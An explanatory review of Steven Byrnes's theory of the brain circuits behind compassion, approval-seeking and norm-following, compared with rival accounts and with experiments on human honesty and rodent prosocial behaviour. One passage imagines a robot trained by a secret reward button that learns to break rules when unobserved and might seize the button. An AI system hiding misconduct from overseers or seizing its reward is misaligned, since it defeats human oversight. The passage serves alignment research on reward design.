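The theory explains both compassion and the wish for approval with one circuit, which is elegant but only weak evidence for it. Byrnes himself says there was no particular reason to expect a single circuit, and that evolution could just as well have produced "two or three or seven different circuits". The argument also depends on how often a person's strongest reactions to others occur while those others are paying attention to them, which nobody seems to have measured.

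### Why learning would not erase the signal

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 for a simpler theory, in which empathy arises by default in brains like ours and needs no special circuit. The brain predicts how rewarding a situation will be from its resemblance to earlier ones. "I am being hugged" and "my friend is being hugged" look similar in the world model, so the brain should assign some of the value of the first to the second. On this view, evolution's main contribution was often to reduce empathy, for instance toward rivals.

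In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that such a spillover would disappear almost at once. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta. One bite corrects that expectation, and no adult likes feta because of tofu. Likewise, someone who watches Ahmed eat tofu doesn't taste anything or feel full, so their critic would soon learn to value their own meals and not Ahmed's. Byrnes grants that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, and that the concepts of one's own happiness and another's overlap throughout life. But he thinks the overlap can't motivate anyone unless something protects it from correction.

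The same problem could arise in the predictor in his own circuit. Suppose it has two inputs, one for the concept of happiness and one for the concept of someone else, with weights of 1 and 0. It responds fully to anyone's happiness. Suppose its owner then sees a happy friend while feeling no pleasure. If learning is on, with a learning rate of 0.5, the error of −1 changes the weights to 0.5 and −0.5, and the response to the friend's happiness drops to zero. As the owner's own happy moments alternate with other people's, the weights approach 1 and −1. The predictor would then respond fully to its owner's happiness and not at all to anyone else's.

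Byrnes avoids this by switching off learning for the weights whenever attention leaves the body, so they stay at 1 and 0 and a friend's happiness keeps registering. The circuit turns that signal into a real reward, so the critic has no error to correct. The critic can keep learning as usual, and it learns that a friend's happiness is good.

In this two-weight example, even a small learning rate during social moments would eventually erase the response. Byrnes's proposal therefore needs either learning to stop almost completely during these moments, by a mechanism he hasn't specified, or something else to restore the response.

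One reader of *Against empathy-by-default* proposed that ordinary learning might be enough to produce empathy in a sufficiently social species. Young children depend on other people, so those people's well-being predicts their own, and being nice continues to be rewarded in almost every setting later in life. Byrnes objected that people drop childhood habits once they are no longer rewarded. As a child he had learned that he mustn't drive a car, but he began driving without a second thought when he was old enough. He added that adolescents are notorious for not caring about their parents' well-being while they still depend on it. The reader's account may well explain much everyday politeness, but the motive it describes lasts only as long as niceness is rewarded, which makes it hard to tell apart from strategic compliance.

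Another reader pointed out that people don't simply copy the feelings they imagine in others. A player who wins a strategy game with a sudden comeback may picture the opponent's dismay and chuckle. This is a problem for the spillover theory, because it implies that picturing the dismay would be unpleasant for the player. Byrnes's circuit can account for the chuckle if the player briefly regards the opponent as an enemy.

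### Differences between people

Byrnes has the impression that people with a lot of sympathy often don't have a strong wish for approval, and vice versa, even though the proposed circuit produces both. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. In his example, Phoebe barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. Another person might react to every passing figure but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it.

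Suppose that Phoebe and the second person each glimpse a happy friend 20 times in one day. Phoebe also makes eye contact with a happy friend 10 times, and the second person does so only twice. If F is 0.5 and P is 0.8, the formula gives each occasion a value of 0.4 × A.

| | A for a glimpse | A for eye contact | Total Sympathy Reward | Total Approval Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
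| Person who avoids eye contact | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.72 |

Through her critic, Phoebe learns mainly to seek approval, while the other person learns mainly to care about friends' happiness. Byrnes thinks the second pattern may explain why many autistic people, as he understands it, care relatively little about being admired but have fairly typical compassion. He also guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal tends to be low, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

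Byrnes traces sociopathy to chronically low arousal. If arousal is always low, both social rewards are weak, while hunger and most other drives, which arousal doesn't multiply, keep their normal strength. In the discussion *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, he adds that low arousal also produces boredom and thrill-seeking, which would explain why sociopaths are often impulsive. His account suggests one place to look for the inherited difference behind callous traits, which twin studies detect but can't locate. A reader of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* asked why sociopaths often still seek dominance or prestige. Low arousal doesn't obviously explain this, because in Byrnes's sketch arousal also multiplies the wish to be feared.

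Byrnes thinks narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong arousal response to other people's attention. One reader didn't fit this account neatly, describing almost no guilt or concern for others but great sensitivity to their opinions. Byrnes guessed that the reader, who has trouble identifying emotions, felt concern without noticing it. The reader disagreed, saying that other people's pain had overwhelmed them as a child but even then had never made them want to help. Byrnes compared this to litter in a park. Someone may pick up a single piece, but they will go elsewhere if a dumpster's worth of garbage covers the ground.

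The analogy is reasonable, but it shows how flexible the account is. In it, weak arousal leads to indifference, strong arousal leads to helping, and very strong arousal leads to avoidance, which can look like indifference. Byrnes also says that an intense reaction to attention may produce narcissism or, if it is too unpleasant, autism. Without an independent way to measure when arousal becomes overwhelming, the account would fit almost any personality. He describes these ideas as "super speculative".

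### Confidence and missing cells

Byrnes is less confident about the parts of his argument that go beyond the detectors and predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the method for reading other people's feelings, but he calls the compassion / spite circuit much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he still describes it as "putative".

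The hypothesis has also changed repeatedly. He now thinks its forerunner, *Spatial attention as a tell for empathetic simulation* (2024), is wrong. While preparing the third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he found errors and muddled thinking in the steps that lead to the circuit. He dropped the spider example he had used to explain why learning must switch on and off, although he still thinks the brain solves that problem roughly as he described. Such revisions are normal at this stage, but they mean that few people can have examined the current version closely.

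Most of the cells are missing too:

| Part of the circuit | Where Byrnes would look | How firm the guess is |
|---|---|---|
| Social attention reflex | Medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus | A guess, based on that area's role in social behavior |
| Predictor of bodily feeling | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, or several other areas | He says he doesn't know |
| Friend and enemy signals | Probably the medial hypothalamus | Nobody has identified them |
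| Signal that turns attention away from the body | Pathways using acetylcholine or serotonin | No strong opinion |
| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem | The best established, since recordings show its activity changing within half a second |

### Objections from readers

Several readers doubted that people recognize feelings in the way Byrnes describes. One suggested that the brain has innate detectors for facial expressions, perhaps including ones too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least not the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that if fleeting expressions set off innate reactions many times a day, we would learn to notice them, as we do with sudden noises and foul smells. This second argument applies only to expressions that people miss. The 2026 study by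 Yu, Katz and Krauzlis gives the reader's idea some support, because it found that separate groups of neurons in the monkey superior colliculus favored threatening and fearful faces. The brain could use both methods, with innate detectors for obvious expressions and the learned route for text messages and absent friends.

The same reader worried that if believing Sally is happy is rewarding, people could cheat the circuit by persuading themselves that she is. Byrnes replied that people can't freely choose their beliefs. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston, for example, can't make themselves believe they are scuba diving off Madagascar. The cortex learns by predicting what it will sense, whether or not the result is pleasant. He accepts that people sometimes deceive themselves about their friends' happiness. But he prefers not to discuss some details of brain algorithms in public, so he declined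 to explain why wishing that Sally were happy doesn't trigger the same reward, and others can't check that part of his answer.

A reader of *Social drives 1* listed everyday feelings that seem not to fit the four kinds of reward: envy of friends, admiration for rivals, pity for wounded enemies, and guilt about things nobody will ever discover. Byrnes answered that envy isn't a social instinct. He said that watching someone drink juice is frustrating because it reminds one of juice one can't have, as an empty lunch bag might. For rivals and enemies, he proposed that the friend-or-enemy signal can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of the person one is thinking about. It would flip halfway through a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan's killings and then praises his leadership. He thinks private guilt arises because people can be sure that nobody will find out and still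 have a faint gut reaction as if somebody might.

The reader also noted that sympathy doesn't grow with the number of victims, whereas stage fright seems to grow with the size of the audience. Byrnes saw no conflict, because a performer can make eye contact with one real person after another, while news of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from anything the innate detectors respond to.

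The reader found each answer plausible but felt that Byrnes was adding parts to his model as he went along. Byrnes conceded that much of his reply was early, low-confidence brainstorming. The rapid flips in particular weaken the theory, because if F can change sign at any moment and nobody can measure it, the formula can fit whatever someone reports feeling.

### What would count against it

The same reader proposed recording activity in the brow and cheek muscles while quickly alternating reminders of a rival's good and bad qualities, to check whether signs of liking and hostility ever appear together. The reader also suggested using virtual reality to vary how many faces in an audience look at a speaker. Byrnes doubted such experiments would be worth the effort, because he could explain either result. If people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more than others do, he could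 say eye contact frightens them, and if they looked less, he could say they were avoiding it. Another reader thought the theory implied that someone who saw no human faces for months might lose their sympathy. Byrnes replied that the theory makes no firm prediction, since the brain's concepts might drift far more slowly than that.

Byrnes is right that such results would be hard to interpret, but this also limits how much everyday experience can support his theory, because a theory that fits either outcome of an experiment gains no support from the one that occurs. Better tests would have to examine the brain directly. Byrnes suggests starting with an innate face detector, tracing the cells it signals, and testing those cells one by one to see whether any produce the social attention reflex. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is feasible within years, would speed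 up the search.

Several findings would damage the hypothesis. Researchers might trace all the detector's connections and find none that turns attention away from the body. They might find that the predictors of bodily feeling keep learning at full speed while an animal attends to a companion, in which case the response to others should fade. They might also find that social rewards don't depend on arousal, which would undermine his explanation of sociopathy. If sympathy and the wish for approval turned out to depend on separate cell groups, the derivation of one from the other would fail, though the method for reading feelings could survive.

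## How people come to follow and enforce norms

On Byrnes's account, people are born with the circuit behind Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when someone who matters to them seems pleased with them. They aren't born wanting to keep promises or wait in line, but learn from the people around them what brings approval. This would explain why norms vary so much, since the same drive could make people honest or ruthless, tidy or scruffy, depending on whose approval they want.

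### From approval to pride

Suppose a girl confesses to breaking a cup, and her aunt, whom she adores, is visibly pleased with her. The girl gets Approval Reward at once, and her critic attaches value to confessing. Later, while her aunt is away, she considers confessing to something else. Short-term predictors respond to thoughts, so picturing her aunt's reaction gives her a fainter version of the same reward. In time she comes to think of herself as honest, and that thought is pleasant too. Byrnes identifies this pleasure with pride.

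Pride depends on how people picture themselves. Byrnes contrasts feeling a pain in one's knee with thinking of oneself as someone with an injured knee. The second thought includes a view of oneself from the outside, which brings other people to mind, so it tends to feel good or bad depending on what they would think. He gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, they will see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit that gets in the way. If their friends are bookish, they will see it the other way round. This also predicts which activity they use willpower for and which desire they would get rid of if they could. Someone who has learned to value honesty in this way wants to be honest and wants to keep that desire.

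Byrnes suspects that people constantly check how they look in others' eyes, in some cases perhaps 10,000 times a day, and mostly without noticing. He wondered why praise for a blog post made him want to reread it, and concluded that he was imagining the person who had praised it enjoying each paragraph. The figure is a guess, and one man's introspection is weak evidence. A reader of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* reported deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional type, and soon beginning to feel proud of selfish acts. If the report is accurate, pride does depend on an imagined judge, but people have some freedom to choose a lenient one.

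People also choose which real people's approval to seek. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or deliberately defy the norms of 40-year-olds. People who think of themselves as rebels have usually taken their norms from somewhere else, such as a film character. The drive for approval makes people want to help a friend, but it also leads them to flatter the friend, hide bad news and compete for credit. It supports honesty only if the people whose approval counts care about honesty and can often detect dishonesty.

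### Why a reward button would not be enough

Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following a rule. Byrnes argues that the robot would come to want people to notice it following rules, and would break them when it expected nobody to notice. He does not expect it to become proud of following rules the way the girl became proud of her honesty. The engineer has to press the button secretly because a robot that knew about it would want it pressed, and might eventually seize it.

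The human reward function has information that the engineer lacks. It receives signals about what the person is thinking, so it can respond to a plan before anyone acts on it. Byrnes compares it to a mind-reader. When someone considers cheating a friend, the thought of the friend's reaction is unpleasant immediately, even if the friend will never find out. In the earlier example of a lie that gains 1 point and costs 5 if detected, this adds a term:

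expected reward for lying = 1 − 5p − d

Here p is the probability of detection and d is the displeasure of imagining disapproval. If nobody can detect the lie, p is 0 and the robot with the button gains 1 by lying. A person whose d is 1.5 would lose 0.5 by lying, so they tell the truth. A person whose d is 0.2 would still gain 0.8.

Byrnes is confident that d is above zero for most people, at least in the short term, but says it might be very small. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't remove the feeling at once. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which would make most people anxious even if they were certain the spider couldn't get out.

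Approval Reward also gives people an ordinary wish to impress others in the future, as Byrnes acknowledges, and that wish can lead to the same concealment as the button. But people also have a second source of reward, which comes whether or not anyone notices what they do. It can also support behavior that only pays off later. A person saving for a car feels proud each time they put money aside, so they don't have to rely on the thought of owning the car in three months.

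### How punishment gets started

Norms last partly because people enforce them. Byrnes first explained enforcement the same way he explained norm-following. If someone's friends wear baggy jeans, mocking a stranger in skinny jeans associates that person with the style their friends like. They feel a little pride as they imagine their friends' reaction, and may enjoy their friends' actual approval later when they tell the story.

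One reader objected that this assumes what it is supposed to explain. If nobody had ever seen anyone punish a liar, punishing one wouldn't show that the punisher valued honesty, so it would earn no approval and nobody would have a reason to begin. Approval could sustain an existing practice of punishment, but something else must have started it. Sympathy for the victims might be enough when the offense does harm, but people also punish harmless offenses such as dressing badly.

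In reply, Byrnes proposed a two-step account that starts with a quarrel that doesn't involve a norm. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying could spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth as an enemy. Beth's displeasure then becomes rewarding to Alice, who gets angry and punishes Beth. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry when someone does something they consider bad.

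Once people know this pattern, they can use anger as a signal. For example, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry with Ella for lying, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry appeals to her. She may work up real anger or just act angry.

This removes the circularity, because anger at being thwarted doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The reader found it plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how the brain moves someone from "friend" to "enemy", which he hasn't yet worked out. Also, Alice punishes Beth because her own dinner is at stake, but people often enforce norms when the offense doesn't affect them. Byrnes's reply explains such cases only by assuming an audience, so someone who punishes in secret must be imagining one. It also doesn't explain why Doris would admire Carol's anger instead of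 finding it unkind, or why some annoyances turn into norms while others stay private quarrels.

Byrnes thinks that enforcing norms does much to hold societies together. By his own rough estimate, about 99% of people have an intrinsic motive to follow and enforce norms, and the rest are sociopaths or similar. He thinks this motive does more than checks and balances to keep most judges and police officers honest, since a good constitution doesn't quickly reform a corrupt society. However, the experiments described below suggest that people's willingness to follow a rule depends a lot on the rule.

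### Rival explanations

Some people think that everyone is really after status and follows norms just to get it. Byrnes contrasts this view with his own using the example of someone who brings Zoe good news. On the status view, they want her to be happy because she will then think more highly of them. On Byrnes's view, Approval Reward makes her being happy with them rewarding in itself, and the gain in status is incidental. He considers this a minor dispute because both theories predict nearly the same behavior. But their predictions seem to differ for good deeds that nobody will ever learn about, since these can't raise anyone's status. A defender of the status view could say that people imagine their status rising, but then the view differs little from Approval Reward.

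Theriault, Young and Barrett (2020) argue in *The sense of should* that people want to meet others' expectations even when they have no reputation to gain. They start from Adam Smith's distinction between wanting others to approve of us and wanting to be what they ought to approve of. They explain this motivation by the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and dealing with surprises takes a lot of energy. If you do something people don't expect, their next actions become harder to predict, so you learn to feel anxious before violating an expectation. This would explain why people wait until the end of a lecture to go to the restroom, or suppress a cough in a quiet hallway.

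Theriault and colleagues also separate this feeling from moral obligation, which can lead someone to tell a truth that nobody wants to hear. Their theory doesn't require an innate circuit for friendship or approval, only a brain that learns from other people and is burdened by unpredictability. But a lie that nobody discovers doesn't make anyone less predictable, so the theory can probably explain private honesty only if anxiety learned around other people persists when the person is alone. Byrnes makes a similar assumption in his spider example.

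A third group of theories concerns "norm psychology", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines as the mechanisms by which people learn, comply with and enforce norms. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others believe natural selection produced mechanisms specialized for this. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes the standard model, which Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich set out in 2006. In this model, one innate mechanism detects norms and infers what they require. Another stores the rules and produces motives to obey them and to punish anyone who doesn't. People learn the rules, so the model allows them to differ between societies.

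The theory's supporters point out that norms exist in every known culture and that children pick them up early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone for dividing things unfairly between other people. The theory explains both obedience and punishment, but only by assuming a motive for each. It also has to solve the symbol grounding problem, because an inherited mechanism would have to recognize which of a child's learned ideas are norms.

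Heyes thinks evolution supplied much less. In her account, people inherit general learning processes that serve many purposes in many species. Children then combine their reasoning and their understanding of other minds into a "cognitive gadget" for thinking explicitly about rules. They do this by interacting with other people, so each generation depends on parents and teachers for the ability to grasp norms as well as for the norms themselves. Westra and Andrews (2023) are broadly sympathetic to this account but think a wider range of processes contributes.

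Another reader, drawing on Heyes's work, suggested to Byrnes that children might absorb kindness from their surroundings without any reward. Byrnes answered that people imitate others because they want to. A boy takes up skateboarding, for example, because the cool kids do it and he admires them. Byrnes added that people in every culture know they could lie, so something has to make honesty more attractive. This is a good reply to the idea that culture alone is enough, but Heyes's theory doesn't clearly depend on it. The general learning processes in her theory could include learning from reward, and Approval Reward, like them, isn't specific to norms.

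The theory that differs most from Byrnes's does not use reward at all. Joel Leibo and other researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, first published it in 2024. A later paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), compares the human mind to a large language model trained on its culture. On this theory, people decide what to do by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like theirs. In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The model predicts that she will eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the model predicts that she will eat the banana instead. The model never calculates how rewarding either fruit would be.

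Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behavior, but argue that pattern completion can explain those effects more simply. If they are right, a machine could follow norms without any social drive. Their theory starts with adults who already know their culture, and they say it explains less about how culture first arose. It therefore doesn't explain how punishment began. It also doesn't easily explain people who know exactly what is appropriate and don't care. A callous man might correctly predict that someone like him would cheat, but that doesn't explain why he is callous.

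Some of the predictions in the table are inferences, because not all of these authors discuss every case.

| Account | Honesty nobody can check | Arbitrary norms | Punishment by bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval Reward | Some, because imagined disapproval is unpleasant | People adopt what those important to them value | Yes, to impress a real or imagined audience |
| Status as the real goal | None, unless the lie might come out | People follow those that bring prestige | Only if others will hear about it |
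| Sense of should | Some, from anxiety learned in company | People follow any rule that others expect them to follow | Unclear |
| Evolved norm psychology | Yes, from an innate motive to comply | People follow whatever they identify as a local norm | Yes, from an innate motive to punish |
| Cognitive gadget | Varies with upbringing | People follow those their community teaches | Yes, where children learn to do it |
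| Appropriateness | Yes, if people like oneself are honest in private | Expected, since culture could have set other patterns | Yes, if punishment is the local custom |

### Honesty that nobody can check

In 2013, the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced a simple test of private honesty. A participant rolls a die where nobody else can see it, reports the number, and receives money in proportion to the report. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the whole group's reports with how often each number should come up.

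*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, final version 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The participants included students, children, bankers and nuns. Some studies used coins or colored balls instead of dice, so the researchers converted every report to a common scale. The lowest-paying report counts as −1, the highest as +1, and the average payment from truthful reporting as 0. If people cared only about money, everyone would score +1. The average was 0.234. On a die that pays its number, this corresponds to an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone is honest and 6 if everyone claims the maximum. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

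The amount of money at stake had almost no effect on lying, although the most a participant could gain by it ranged from a few cents to $50. A simple version of Approval Reward doesn't easily explain this. If imagined disapproval were a fixed penalty, like d in the formula above, many more people should have lied for $50 than for 50 cents. The penalty presumably rises with the stakes, which is plausible because a friend would think worse of someone who lied for more money.

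Participants who reported many times didn't become less honest with practice. In the repeated coin-flip experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 people claimed the winning side every time. If people were honest in private only because they predicted praise, their honesty should have begun to fade when no praise came. But these sessions were short compared with a lifetime of earlier learning, so a critic that learns slowly could produce the same result.

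Many people seem to lie a little while trying to look honest. In the die experiments, participants reported the second-highest number more often than chance allows, perhaps because a five looks less suspicious than a six. To find out how much appearances matter, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn that contained either 10% or 60% high-paying outcomes. The share of people who lied upward was almost 30 percentage points larger with the 60% urn.

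The urn should matter to someone who wants to look honest. Suppose that 30% of people who draw the low outcome claim the high one. With the first urn, 10 people in 100 truthfully report the high outcome and 27 falsely claim it, so 73% of the claims are lies. With the second, 60 report it truthfully and 12 falsely, so only 17% are lies. A liar attracts much less suspicion in the second case. If people only disliked the act of lying, the contents of the urn shouldn't affect whether they lie.

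In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied. Participants exaggerated significantly less than when the draw was private. Of the many theories the researchers considered, only two fitted all the results. In both, people want to be honest and also to look honest.

That combination fits Approval Reward well, since Byrnes expects people to care about both real observers and their own picture of themselves. The strict status theory can explain why people want to look honest, but not why they want to be honest. However, an innate motive to comply, a learned anxiety or a cultural habit could each produce the wish to be honest, and the results don't distinguish between them. The participants also had an audience, because they had to report a number to a researcher, who might think them greedy even without proof that they had lied.

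### Rules that serve no purpose

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people would follow an arbitrary rule that cost them money and helped nobody. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a finish line, with a red traffic light on the way. They began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions told them that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also that they could move at any time and would earn most by moving quickly. Waiting cost them about half of their money.

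In the baseline experiments, between 55% and 70% of participants waited, although they were alone and anonymous and moving early hurt nobody. When the researchers first checked that participants understood what waiting would cost, 58% waited. Without this check, 70% did, so some may have waited because they weren't paying attention. In an abstract version without a traffic light, 60% waited, close to the 58% in the group that was checked, so habits learned in real traffic probably don't explain much of the waiting.

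The researchers then asked people what they would do if various proportions of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. When at most a fifth disapproved, 35% said they would wait. When more than four-fifths did, 56% would. Individual answers varied a great deal:

| What the person would do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Wait however few people disapproved | 19% |
| Wait once enough people disapproved | 30% |
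| Never wait | 29% |
| Follow no steady pattern | 22% |

The second row is what we would expect from both Approval Reward and the sense of should. Gächter and colleagues also found that people prone to shame were more likely to wait. Those who would wait regardless might have an innate respect for rules, or might imagine a judge whose views don't depend on the other participants. Because 29% would never wait, it is hard to believe that people adopt almost any rule they are given. That figure is compatible with Byrnes's estimate that about 99% of people have a motive to follow norms, since someone can ignore a pointless rule in a game and still care about honesty.

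Other people's behavior mattered too. When participants watched a group and one member broke the rule, the share who waited fell by about eight percentage points. Even after watching six out of six people break it, 55% waited. By contrast, Abeler and colleagues changed participants' beliefs about how many others claimed the high outcome in their lying experiments, and found no effect on what participants reported. Perhaps people already know what they think about lying, and look to others only when a rule has no obvious purpose.

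In another version of the traffic light task, moving early canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. This raised the share who waited by only about seven percentage points, so concern for others added little to people's existing motives for waiting. Participants were anonymous, but the software recorded every move, and some may have waited because they thought the researchers wanted them to. That would still be a response to what other people expect, but it would make the experiment weaker evidence about how people behave when they think nobody will ever know.

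### Punishment by bystanders

The experiments on punishment are the hardest for reputation-based theories to explain. Heyes describes games in which anonymous players paid to punish others who had contributed nothing to a shared fund. In other games, people paid to punish a player whose behavior hadn't affected them. Supporters of an evolved norm psychology see this as evidence of an innate motive to punish. Byrnes would have to say that the punishers imagined someone approving, or that they felt sympathy for the victim and so came to see the offender as an enemy.

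Leibo and colleagues suggest that punishment also teaches bystanders what their group considers acceptable. They mention that among the Turkana of East Africa, a warrior's peers punish him for cowardice. This helps explain why a group would benefit from punishment, but an individual still needs a reason to take on the effort and risk of punishing someone.

Theriault and colleagues complain that researchers often explain why people enforce norms by citing "moral outrage" or "negative emotions", which name the motive without explaining how it works. Byrnes offers a more specific mechanism, in which the friend-or-enemy signal changes sign and makes the offender's displeasure rewarding. But he hasn't explained what would make the signal change when the offense was against somebody else.

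## What experiments show about social motivation in the brain

Brain experiments on motivation can address three questions: where a drive is located, how the brain learns from reward, and what rule determines the reward. For thirst, the drive is located in some cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal needs water. Dopamine neurons respond when the animal drinks, and this learning signal updates the animal's critic. The rule is roughly that water is good when the blood is too salty. An engineer building a thirsty robot could ignore the location and already has a learning signal in temporal difference learning, but would need to know the rule.

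In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes complains that far more papers study how reward changes the brain through dopamine than study what the reward function is. He wants to know what kind of reward function would lead people, given ordinary experience, to desire revenge, care about fairness or want to hang out with the cool kids. He says he has no good answers yet, and expects the true ones to be more complicated than any he has seen in the literature.

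### The need for company

Wanting company may be the simplest social drive. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied it in adult female mice, because fighting and mating complicate the behavior of males. They housed sisters that had lived together alone for up to five days, then measured how much they interacted during a ten-minute reunion. The longer the separation, the more contact the mice sought. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

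The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, with a miniature microscope that shows which cells are active. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when her sister returned. Another group was active during reunions, and most of its cells inhibit other neurons, including those in the first group.

The researchers made both groups of cells sensitive to light so they could switch them on. Switching on the isolation cells made mice that already had company seek more of it, and mice avoided a chamber where these cells were switched on. Switching on the reunion cells made isolated mice less eager for contact, and mice preferred the chamber where those cells were switched on. The reunion cells also connect to the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. When sisters met again, dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens,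 a part of the striatum involved in reward.

The study also gives some evidence about what the rule is. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had lived alone, so sound and smell weren't enough. Blind mice behaved much like sighted ones. After crossing a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times, isolated mice sought less contact with their sisters, while crossing a bare tunnel made no difference. The soft cloth quieted more than 90% of the isolation cells and activated about 35% of the reunion cells, though the figures come from only 42 cells.

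The rule is roughly that gentle touch is rewarding when a mouse has gone without it. A programmer could write it in a few lines, but it would have the same weakness as LeCun's simple social rewards, because a cloth tube partly satisfies it. The rule may involve more than touch, since the reunion cells responded much more to a sister than to an unfamiliar female.

The two opposed cell groups resemble the hunger circuit on which Byrnes modeled his friend and enemy signals. They also lie in the medial preoptic area, where he would look for the social attention reflex. But a mouse could need company and still not care about her companion's pain. The study is perhaps more helpful on inherited differences. Six strains of mice varied greatly in how much they sought contact after isolation, and the isolation cells were more active in the most sensitive strain than in a moderately sensitive one.

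### Comforting a companion

In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how mice respond to pain in others by injecting one mouse in the back of the neck with melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom. A mouse can't easily groom that spot itself, but its cagemate groomed it and licked the injury, mostly in the first 15 minutes. Adding a local anesthetic to the injection reduced this care, so the cagemate was responding to the pain, not just the injection.

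The helpers seemed to become stressed themselves. Their stress hormone levels were higher when a clear divider kept them from touching the injured mouse, and a drug that blocks the stress response made them groom less. The researchers traced the behavior from the hypothalamus, where some cells release the chemical messenger vasopressin, to the central amygdala and then to the dopamine area. Destroying the amygdala cells reduced care. Switching them on made mice groom even healthy companions, and some mice made licking movements when no other mouse was there.

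In Byrnes's circuit, the observer doesn't have to feel the other's stress. These mice apparently did feel it, so they may have helped in order to relieve their own discomfort. However, when they could choose between a cagemate in pain and a healthy one, they spent more time near the one in pain. If they only wanted relief, moving away should have worked too. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* (Fadok, 2026), a commentary on the study, points out that nobody knows which sensory inputs activate the vasopressin cells, so nobody can state the rule.

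Comforting adults may have evolved from caring for young. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 experiment in which mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When researchers silenced cells in the medial preoptic area that had been active around pups, the mice comforted adults less. Both kinds of care released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. According to a summary from Peking University, the two behaviors use only partly overlapping groups of cells.

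*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that female rats will press a lever to get access to pups, sometimes more often than they press it for cocaine. Yet even for parental care, which researchers have studied for decades, the review calls it an open question how signals from infants become rewarding.

### Rats that free or feed companions

Some behavioral experiments show more about what an animal responds to, even without brain recordings. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a male rat in an arena with another rat shut in a clear tube that only the free rat could open. They ran this for an hour a day over 12 days, and counted a rat as an opener if it freed the other at least three times, including on two days in a row. The free rats were all from a white strain, but some of the trapped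 rats were from a black-and-white strain.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with a white rat | Its cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with a white rat | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with a black-and-white rat | Its cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had never met a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Had once lived with a black-and-white rat | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
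| Grew up with black-and-white rats | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with black-and-white rats | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

Spending about two weeks with one black-and-white rat led most rats to help strangers of that strain. White rats that had grown up among black-and-white ones rarely helped their own kind. The one exception was the only pup that had been with other white pups after its eyes opened. Rats therefore don't seem to have an innate preference for their own strain, but they may inherit a way of learning whom to help. The groups were small, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* found effects of strain or familiarity in four of the seven studies that looked for them.

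Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the rats wanted to end the trapped rat's distress, while others think they wanted company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first trained rats to open the door, then found that they opened it more often when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty. We would expect this on either view. There is less support for the stronger claim that rats will also share food with the rat they release. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, looked for such sharing with more systematic methods and didn't find it.

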